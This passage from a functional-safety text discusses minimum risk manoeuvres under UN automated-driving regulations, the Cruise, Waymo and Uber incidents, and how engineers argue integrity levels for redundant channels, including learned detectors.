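| 19 s | The car stands still | 524 m |

If the driver never responds, the car has to stop before it reaches an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit. At 130 km/h, the demand for the driver to take over must therefore come at least 524 metres ahead.

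The system must keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it, for instance because something blocks the road. If a fault caused the demand, the system must still keep driving for about 19 seconds despite that fault. In practice, the regulation requires fail-operational design against single failures. After a severe failure, however, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The loss of one sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation.

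The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. It must detect at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it doesn't, it must warn the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it must issue the transition demand. A driver who falls asleep may thus get 30 seconds without a warning, 15 with one, 10 of transition demand and 9 of braking. The system has to drive for all of that time, about a minute. The design can do without the driver as a barrier, which is sensible because people are unreliable at taking over.

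The vehicle must make its final stop where risk is reduced as much as the circumstances allow. Those circumstances include system failures, so the regulation defines minimal risk by what the vehicle can still achieve. The rule for speeds above 60 km/h partly compensates for this by requiring manufacturers to build vehicles that can reach the hard shoulder.

Under the regulation, the system continues to operate after emergency braking for another road user, but switches off after a minimum risk manoeuvre. The driver then can't reactivate it until the next engine start. Restarting the engine doesn't repair any fault, but the system must then pass a self-check before it can drive again.

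### The new rules for driverless vehicles

Regulation 157 is written for vehicles with somebody in the driver's seat. A newer UN regulation also covers vehicles without a driver. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reported the 24 June vote and gave January 2027 as the effective date, but the text was still legally a draft in early October. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation, provisionally number 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. It would enter into force on the day it counts as adopted. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle software vendor, a parallel regulation with the same technical requirements lets countries write them into their own laws.

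The new text replaces "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", a more accurate name. AUTOCRYPT describes two kinds of feature, one that relies on a fallback user and one that never needs one. With the first kind, the system must check that the user is ready before handing over, and the car must reach the mitigated risk condition by itself if the user doesn't respond.

UNECE's proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules specify when a vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition, but not how or where. Under this guidance, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It may stop in its lane or drive as far as the nearest parking spot. In April 2026, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* proposed clarifying that, after leaving the ODD, both kinds of feature must aim for a safe location that complies with traffic rules.

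This flexibility leaves a gap in reporting. Manufacturers must report cases in which a vehicle failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out that this duty doesn't cover a vehicle that reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation doesn't define, or conflicts on the way there. A company could therefore have no failures to report in this category even if its cars were stopping in junctions.

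The drafts will depend more on the manufacturer's own argument than Regulation 157 does. In UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), Japan's representative explains that they rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer that wants a test for the minimal risk manoeuvre itself can use ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024).

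### A pullover with a person under the car

The goal of all these rules is a stopped vehicle, and some favor stopping at the side of the road over stopping in the lane. On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi injured a pedestrian in San Francisco because it followed that preference. A human-driven car had hit her and thrown her into the path of the robotaxi, which belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi also hit her, and its left wheel ran over her before it stopped.

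The engineering firm Exponent later reconstructed the crash and found that the car could have made an emergency stop where it was, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian 6 metres*. Instead, its software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision and tried to pull over. The car moved forward about 6 metres, at 12.4 km/h, with the woman underneath.

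Most of the pedestrian's body was out of the lidar's view. But Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a wide-angle camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. It also had the car's position wrong and did not recognise that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance.

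Cruise accepts this sequence and calls the first impact unavoidable, which fits Exponent's finding that the car could not have predicted it. But Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Luu's summary of the investigation Cruise commissioned from a law firm lists the state's complaint that Cruise had not disclosed the forward movement. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their software so that they would stay still after a similar crash.

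Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scraped door, since a car that stays in the lane blocks traffic and may get hit from behind. But it requires more perception than standing still, because the car has to detect what is beside and beneath it. This car had just misjudged a collision, which was good reason to doubt its perception, yet it chose a demanding mode on the ladder.

A safer rule makes standing still the default after any contact and requires positive evidence before the vehicle moves again. The truck follows this rule, because a worker has to inspect it after the strip touches something. The rule is easy to defend in a warehouse or on a city street. On a motorway, where the next car may arrive at 130 km/h, staying put could kill the passengers, so the designer needs a way to check whether anybody is under the car. Failing to detect a person would not be enough evidence, because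 the Cruise car's software also reported no person to its planner.

### Many cars waiting for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes how Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

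Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask for confirmation before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. They sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

This could happen without a defect in any car. Each one waited for an answer, as its designers intended, and the arrangement worked as long as few cars asked for help at once. To illustrate the problem with invented figures, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each of which asks for help once in five hours, and ten employees who can each answer 120 requests an hour. The fleet makes 200 requests an hour and the employees can answer 1,200, so no car waits long.

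In a power cut, each car makes four requests for every hour it drives, so the fleet would make 4,000 requests an hour if all the cars kept moving. A waiting car makes no new requests, so the queue settles when 300 cars are moving and making 1,200 requests an hour. The other 700 are standing still, and the average wait is 700/1,200 of an hour, or 35 minutes.

The employees are a common cause of failure for the whole fleet. Analyzing one car would never reveal this, because a single car in a power cut gets its answer in seconds. The designer has to consider what happens when every machine degrades at once. A car also needs a time limit for waiting, after which it does something that requires no answer, such as pulling over.

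According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park as the blackout continued, so the cars could return to their depots in waves. But in The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called a Waymo chief executive to have the cars removed, after reports that they were obstructing emergency vehicles.

Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. It would also update its software to give the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". According to LexisNexis (2025), the confirmation process dated from Waymo's early deployment, and the company was adapting it to its current size. In the invented fleet, cutting the requests to a tenth would reduce them to 400 an hour and clear the queue. But the confirmations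 were meant to help the car make the safest choice. If they sometimes corrected a mistake, the update reduces congestion at the expense of some protection at each junction, and the loss could be measured only by counting those corrections.

Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, specialists in automated vehicle safety, want to require further permits for operators whose fleets pass a certain size. The operators would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman pointed out that the same behaviour would have been a more serious problem in an earthquake.

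A smaller version of this problem could occur in the warehouse. If the wireless network fails and all the trucks stop, each is in its safe state with respect to the person in front of it, but one may be blocking a fire exit. The designer can mark such places as areas where a truck must not stop if it can still creep 12 metres, and where it must never wait for instructions.

### Where stopping is the hazard

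Some machines, like the aircraft described earlier, can't safely stop at once, so their backups have to keep working until the machine reaches a safer place to stop. The next table uses the same two channels as before, each failing once in 10,000 hours, and counts only cases in which the main channel fails first.

| Machine | What the backup has to do | Time needed | Rate at which both fail, if independent |
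|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | Brake | 1 second | 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour |
| Motorway car | Wait for the driver, then stop | 19 seconds | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour |
| Burning train | Drive 6 km out of a tunnel at 80 km/h | 4.5 minutes | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Airliner | Fly to an airport | 3 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |

Aviation authorities usually allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Two such channels would exceed this limit thirtyfold in an airliner even if they were independent, so the aircraft needs better channels or more of them. If the channels share 1% of their failures, the figure in every row rises to about 10⁻⁶, and the truck no longer benefits from its short stop.

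Stopping is normally the safe response for a train, and railway signalling depends on it. In a tunnel fire, stopping is dangerous because smoke collects around the stationary train and the passengers have to escape through it. An automatic system that brakes whenever it detects smoke would be right on open track but could be fatal in a tunnel. The system therefore has to determine whether the train is in a tunnel, using a source that the fire won't disable. Position markers on the track, combined with a map of the tunnels, are a better choice than a camera.

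In surgery, the right response can change from one minute to the next. A robot that holds a needle outside the patient can stop. With the needle inside, a rigid arm may tear tissue when the patient breathes, while a limp one may let the needle drop. Withdrawing the needle along the path it entered by may be best, but the robot needs working position sensors and motors to do that. A heart-lung machine can't stop for more than a few minutes at normal body temperature without risking brain damage, so its operators keep a hand crank ready. The crank needs no electricity or software, and the person who turns it is already beside the machine with no other job.

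## How the layers failed together: the 2018 Uber test vehicle crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to intervene if the other safeguards failed. It also had software that could brake in an emergency and a collision avoidance system built in by Volvo, but none of these safeguards prevented the crash.

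The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from data the car recorded. The car reported no sensor faults. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and the car approached at about 72 km/h, the speed limit.

### From detection to impact

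| Time before impact | Speed | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Changes several times between vehicle and unknown | Changes between the two paths above |
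| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency for the first time. The car had slowed slightly before then for a right turn at the next junction. The software then held back its braking for one second, as its developers intended, without alerting the operator. At 0.2 seconds, it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, which may not have begun before the operator turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

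### Perception and path prediction

The first layer was meant to detect early that someone's path would cross the car's, so that the car could slow down gently. There was room for this, since Herzberg was 107 metres away at the first detection and even the warehouse truck's mild braking of 2 m/s² would have stopped the car in 98 metres.

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its classification. For a vehicle, the goal was usually to follow its lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new. It couldn't work out the speed of an object with no history, so several times it predicted that Herzberg would stand still. When a classification lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a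 vehicle or bicycle normally would.

Classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the person's movement, and only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

The NTSB notes that driving systems of this kind rely on machine learning. Unstable classifications are a common weakness of learned perception, so the developers should have expected them. The conventional software around the learned component made these errors worse, because its rules discarded the pedestrian's tracking history and ignored pedestrians crossing between junctions. Those rules were ordinary design decisions. Engineers could have specified that an object keeps its history when its classification changes, and then tested this.

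Uber knew that pedestrians might cross away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people doing so. Their training included motorised dummies that moved into the road, but Uber had not prepared its software for this hazard.

A supervisor that ignored classifications and braked for any solid object in the lane would have had little time. Herzberg was partly in the lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 28 metres away. With the truck's latency of 0.3 seconds and the braking of 9 m/s² that police measured on that road, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. Tracking her movement across the road would have given a much larger margin.

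### Emergency braking

The second layer was meant to handle hazards that the first had recognised too late. The software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. (The second limit, on what engineers call jerk, meant that the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking.)

In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If it could then avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it couldn't, it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

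Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable, since needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about 18 months, although the NTSB doesn't say whether hard braking played a part. But the delay used up most of the remaining time. At 70 km/h, the car covers more than 19 metres in a second, and Herzberg was only about 22 metres away when the delay began.

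Removing the delay alone would not have helped, because the software would still not have braked for a collision it couldn't avoid. The following estimates start from the recorded speed at 1.2 seconds and ignore any delay in the brakes themselves.

| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within the original limits | about 56 km/h |
| Immediate braking with a jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 37 km/h |

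The last row uses the jerk limit Uber adopted after the crash. At 37 km/h, the car would have had about a third of the kinetic energy it had at 63 km/h. The delay, the jerk limit and the rule against braking only to soften an impact therefore all had to change for this layer to help much. An assessor who examined them one at a time could have underestimated their combined effect.

### Volvo's collision avoidance

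Volvo's system could warn the driver of an impending collision and brake automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. It assessed collision risk using its own radar and camera, so it didn't depend on Uber's path prediction. However, it switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was controlling the car.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a document from the investigation's public docket, gives two reasons. Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, so each was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash by moving its own radars to another frequency and agreeing with Volvo on priorities for the braking commands.

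Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver did nothing, the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 cases, because the braking gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 16 km/h.

These results come from the system's manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked ideally. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which the system could avoid or mitigate a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was travelling at nearly 44 mph when the simulated braking began. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, provided better evidence by repeating the crash on a closed course with the same car model, the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed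 down considerably before hitting it.

Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking system, which would brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber's own system didn't fully replace it because it would not brake for that purpose. The NTSB therefore concluded that switching off Volvo's system had removed a layer of safety redundancy.

### The operator and her supervisors

The operator was meant to catch whatever the software missed. Uber required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake. She had several things a human barrier needs: three weeks of training, the authority to take over at any moment, and a view of the road that didn't depend on the software.

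The operator would also have had enough time to prevent the crash if she had been watching. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and from there Herzberg was clearly visible 74 metres ahead. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and start braking in time.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again with about 1 second left. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. If she had missed every hazard that arose while she was looking down, she would have reduced the risk only about threefold. Many of her glances were short, so the true figure may have been better. But the usual credit for an operator, a tenfold risk reduction, assumes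 a clear alarm, and the only alarm here came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people tend to stop checking automation that nearly always works. Uber's main protection against this inattention had been a second employee in the passenger seat, who recorded the car's mistakes on a laptop. In September and October 2017, the company gave both jobs to one person. It had installed a tablet that made the recording easier, and it wanted to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people. In making the change, Uber treated the second employee as a record keeper, although that person could also have noticed a pedestrian or a colleague watching television.

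Uber's supervisors were another layer. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes a ban on using phones while driving and posters near the drivers' lounge that repeated it. A camera in each car filmed the operator, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings, usually only after somebody reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they still found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash, who had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

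### What the layers had in common

| Layer | Did it need Uber's path prediction? | Did it need this operator's attention? | State on the night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary slowing and steering | Yes | No | Working from wrong predictions |
| Emergency braking | Yes | Yes, when the software held back | Suppressed, then ruled out |
| Alarm | Yes | Yes | Too late |
| Operator | No | Yes | Looking down |
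| Volvo's automatic braking | No | No | Switched off |
| Second employee | No | No | Removed about five months earlier |
| Supervisors' camera checks | No | No | Rarely carried out |

The first three layers shared a cause of failure, their dependence on one path prediction. None could act until that prediction showed a collision, 4.4 seconds after the first detection. Counting them as separate barriers would have been a mistake even if each had worked as its developers intended.

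The layers that did not depend on the prediction or this operator were missing or hardly used. The second employee would not have been fully independent of the first, because both could have come to trust the same car too much. Volvo's braking would have been largely independent once the radars no longer interfered with each other.

The remaining layers all relied on the operator. Uber could suppress braking because she was there to take over, and she was the protection that remained when it switched off Volvo's system. Yet Uber then gave her another task and removed her colleague. Each decision might have been defensible with the other protections in place, but together they made safety depend on one person's constant attention.

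Nobody had the full-time job of examining how the layers worked in combination. Uber's test division had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also performed the safety manager's duties.

### The Board's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. Contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

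In *Death By Uber 4*, Green agrees with the NTSB report's emphasis on the inevitable loss of vigilance after so many uneventful trips. He therefore finds it inexplicable that NTSB named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. The operator did break a rule she knew, and she did more than let her mind wander. But Green's objection is sound for the design of a safety function. NTSB writes that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so a designer has to expect such lapses and provide for them.

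The investigation led to six recommendations:

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Make developers submit safety self-assessments before road tests |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including how developers monitor operators |
| Arizona | Require applications with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators |
| Arizona | Have experts review applications before it grants a permit |
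| American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell the other states about the crash and encourage the same two steps |
| Uber | Finish introducing a safety management system |

NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that the recommendation to Uber was closed in April 2024, after another developer acquired the division. It also lists a closure in December 2020, apparently of the recommendation to the motor vehicle administrators, but none for NHTSA or Arizona. Closure doesn't necessarily mean that the recipient did what NTSB asked.

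Uber resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 9 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 29 metres from its speed in Tempe. Volvo's system now stayed on, and Uber's software braked without the one-second delay, even when braking could only make an impact less severe. The software kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.

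Two employees rode in each car again. A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also created an independent safety department. According to the NTSB, Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

When Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own test of a single case that its engineers already knew well. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the delay. That result covers only speeds up to 25 mph, so it doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe.

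### Questions for an assessor beforehand

An assessor could have found most of these weaknesses without predicting this particular crash. The following questions needed only design documents, recordings the company already had and some arithmetic:

1. **What happens to an object's predicted path when its classification keeps changing?** Replaying recordings of people crossing between junctions would have shown the software repeatedly discarding their movement.
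2. **How far does the car travel at its top permitted speed before each response takes effect?** The one-second delay alone costs 20 metres at 45 mph, before the brakes begin to build up.
3. **What does the car do when it can no longer avoid a collision?** The answer was an alarm and a gradual slowdown, even though harder braking could have reduced the injury.
4. **Which protection still works if the path prediction is wrong and the operator looks down for five seconds?** With Volvo's system off and the passenger seat empty, there was none.
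5. **What else did a removed layer do besides its official task?** The tablet replaced the second employee's laptop, but not their view of the road.
6. **How often do operators look away, and for how long?** The cameras in the cars could have supplied a figure before the company went from two people to one.
7. **Who has the authority to stop the tests if these answers are unsatisfactory, and does that person also answer for keeping the cars on the road?**

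## Setting and defending the integrity claim

Counting layers overstated the protection in the Uber car, because three of them depended on the same path prediction. A designer who claims a SIL has to rule out this weakness and also pass three checks, for which Reeve (2014), in *Systematic Capability for Elements*, suggests an order:

1. The hardware of each subsystem tolerates enough faults for the SIL.
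2. The developers worked rigorously enough to keep systematic failures out.
3. The failure rates of the subsystems add up to less than the SIL allows.

The claim can't be higher than the weakest of the three results. The second check uses systematic capability, a scale from SC 1 to SC 4. SC 2, for example, represents confidence that a part meets the systematic requirements of SIL 2, as long as its user follows the safety manual.

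### Rules for combining parts

When several independent parts do the same job, IEC 61508 allows the combination an SC one level above the lowest among them, however many parts there are. Two SC 1 sensors can therefore reach SC 2, but three SC 2 sensors can reach only SC 3. The hardware rule can allow a larger gain from redundancy. In one of Reeve's examples, three redundant parts qualify for SIL 4 under the hardware rule but only for SC 3, so the subsystem gets SIL 3.

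A part gets its SC through a full development lifecycle, through a record of reliable use, or by meeting separate requirements for existing software. A learned detector lacks the precise specification that a lifecycle starts from. A record of use is valid only for the same detector in the same conditions, so it no longer applies once the detector is retrained. The detector therefore normally has no SC for the rule to raise by a level.

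Automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) run from A to D, with D the strictest. ISO 26262 lets a designer divide a requirement between redundant parts, which can lower the ASIL of each. The definition quoted in Microchip's *System Design Approach* requires "sufficient independence" for this. A designer may split ASIL D into C and A, B and B, or D and QM (quality management, which carries no safety rating). Only the last split suits a learned component that can't earn a rating, and it leaves the supervisor to meet the whole requirement at ASIL D. ASTM's pattern for aircraft has the same effect, because the bounding parts need the assurance level of the function they bound.

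IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, deals with ordinary control systems, which are not developed as safety equipment. According to Kenexis's functional safety podcast, an analyst may claim that such a system reduces risk by at most a factor of 10, and may count at most two items from it in one accident scenario. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* explains that British inspectors call a factor of 10 or less "sub-SIL".

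Even a factor of 10 can be useful. The pressure vessel described earlier needs a risk reduction of 150. If its learned controller were credited with the full 10, the relief valve would have to supply only 15, which is in the SIL 1 band instead of SIL 2. But the owner can't count the controller as a defence against pressure rises that it causes itself. Kenexis also warns that a hot standby, a second controller ready to take over, does not count as redundancy here; if both run the same program, an error in it affects both.

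### Looking for what the parts share

All these rules depend on independence. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* counts a protection layer as independent only if it demonstrably has no potential for common-cause failures with any other claimed layer. Almost no two parts of the same truck would pass this test applied literally, since they share at least a chassis and a floor. In practice, analysts search for shared causes and remove each one, detect it in time, or add its rate to the claim.

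This search is called a dependent-failure analysis. The analyst lists everything each channel needs and compares the lists. For a truck with a camera detector and a scanner-based supervisor, the comparison might produce the following:

| Possible overlap | How it could defeat both channels | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One wheel sensor reads low, so both underestimate the stopping distance | Traces every input back to a physical device |
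| Data | Both use an old map that shows a busy aisle as closed to people | Lists maps, calibration files, training images and labelling rules |
| Power | A voltage dip restarts both computers at once | Follows the wiring back to the battery |
| Timing | A crowded network delays both sets of readings by half a second | Measures the longest delays with all other software running |
| Assumptions | Both teams assume that nobody moves faster than 1.6 m/s, and someone runs | Has an outsider compare both specifications with the hazard analysis |

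Software can do part of this work. The SafeDSE design tool treats all processors on one card as a single fault-containment region because they share power and a clock. It also generates a safety argument in which each claim rests on more detailed ones. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki report that automatic checks supported 49% to 62% of the most detailed claims in its arguments, and people have to find evidence for the rest.

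Shared assumptions are the hardest to find. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, one mistaken assumption about what made a computer healthy disabled both the fuel control and the low-fuel alarm. The aircraft had two computers for pumping fuel between its tanks, and the one that seemed healthier controlled the data bus. That computer had a fault that kept it from sending anything on the bus, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device detected low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew made an emergency landing in Amsterdam.

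IEC (2010) gives a method for calculating how much common causes add to the probability of failure, but the method covers only hardware-related causes. It would include the voltage dip, but not a posture missing from the training images of two detectors.

### A channel that may be perfect

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two channels is usually wrong, because the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an exception. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that it may contain no design faults.

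Call the complicated channel A and the simple one B. B is perfect if it never violates its critical safety requirement, however long it operates. On any demand, there are four possibilities:

| | B is perfect | B is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| A works | Safe | Safe |
| A fails | Safe | Possibly unsafe |

Only the last case can cause an accident. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does, so:

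P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B

Here p_A is the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B is the probability that B is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because B's imperfection is a permanent property that doesn't vary between demands, so learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't change the probability that A will fail on the next demand. If B failed on a particular demand, however, that would suggest the demand is a hard one and that A is more likely to fail on it too.

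The bound requires that either channel can bring the machine to a safe state by itself and that they share almost nothing else. It covers only design faults, so the designer has to add hardware failures separately. It also takes p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor can only estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the requirements, and then trust B less too.

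Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They consider 10⁻⁵ a plausible value for C, 10⁻³ for p_A and 10⁻² for p_B, which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of this comes from C, so cutting B's probability of imperfection tenfold, to 10⁻³, would lower the total only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Similarly, assessors in Britain's nuclear industry don't accept claims below 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures.

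That is good enough for a reactor that seldom needs its protection system. The truck meets 10 people an hour, so a C of 10⁻⁵ would by itself allow 0.0001 dangerous failures an hour, a hundred times the target. Littlewood and Rushby argue that C is unnecessary if B is a monitor that checks a simple safety property, different in kind from A's detailed requirements. The bound is then:

dangerous failures per hour ≤ M + F_A × p_B

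F_A is A's hourly rate of dangerous failures, and M is the rate due to mechanisms that both use, such as a shared sensor. This argument is convincing when separate people derive the monitored property directly from the hazard analysis. If one engineer wrote both specifications, an assessor should keep C.

### Why perception seldom qualifies

A monitor can work exactly as specified and still give a wrong result. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. An onboard monitor was specified to treat any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset of the bus, and the instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

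Littlewood and Rushby conclude that perfection is the wrong measure for how well a monitored property matches the event it is meant to detect. The match is better on some occasions than on others, so it has a reliability, like channel A. "Brake if anything reflects the beam within 3.7 metres" is a property that a short program could check perfectly. "Brake if there is a person in the path" is the event that matters, and the two can differ. Suppose that, in 1 of every 1,000 encounters in which the truck's detector misses someone, the person is leaning out of a rack above the scanner's plane. Then:

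0.01 misses per hour × 0.001 = 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour

This is ten times the truck's target, even if the supervisor's program has no faults.

The bound is weaker still for a learned supervisor. Its developers already know that it makes mistakes, so its probability of imperfection is 1 and the bound reduces to F_A, as if the supervisor weren't there. The supervisor may catch many of the detector's misses, but the designer has to measure joint failures to show how many. Developers also can't keep the claim by correcting each mistake as they find it, because Littlewood and Rushby require them to replace the whole channel if the final assessment reveals a single failure.

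A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relaxes the condition somewhat by analysing a channel that is only "quasi-perfect". But it describes the original bound as applying to special cases, in which the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A network that misses 1 person in 1,000 is far from being quasi-perfect or possibly perfect.

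### Three designs for the truck

The truck's target is at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. In the first design, the whole claim rests on a certified scanner, and the learned detector can only add stops. In the second, the designer counts the detector toward the claim and adds a supervisor, a small conventional program that is 99% likely to be perfect. The third has two learned detectors, either of which can stop the truck, and they both miss 1 person in 10,000, as in the earlier example.

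| Design | Dangerous failures per hour | Source of systematic capability | Effect of retraining a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified scanner | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | Every part of the stopping function | None, if the detector can only add stops |
| Detector and supervisor | 10⁻⁴, plus shared failures | The supervisor alone | The detector's miss rate needs a new estimate |
| Two learned detectors | 10⁻³ | None | The joint miss rate needs a new estimate |

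The first figure is the sum of invented failure rates for wear: 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the scanner, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the logic, and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the relay and brakes. It meets the target, and the function can reach SIL 2 if every part also has at least SC 2. The comparison slightly favours this design because its figure omits design faults in the scanner, which nobody quantifies, whereas design faults make up almost all of the other two figures.

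An assessor should ask for the scanner's certificate and safety manual, and check that the truck meets the manual's restrictions on mounting, dust and temperature. The assessor should also see measurements of the stopping distance with the heaviest load, and proof that no output of the detector can mute the scanner or delay the brakes. An update can void the claim even if the scanner is unchanged. For example, if new software raises the top speed from 2 to 2.5 m/s, the trigger distance for a person walking towards the truck grows from 3.7 to 4.8 metres.

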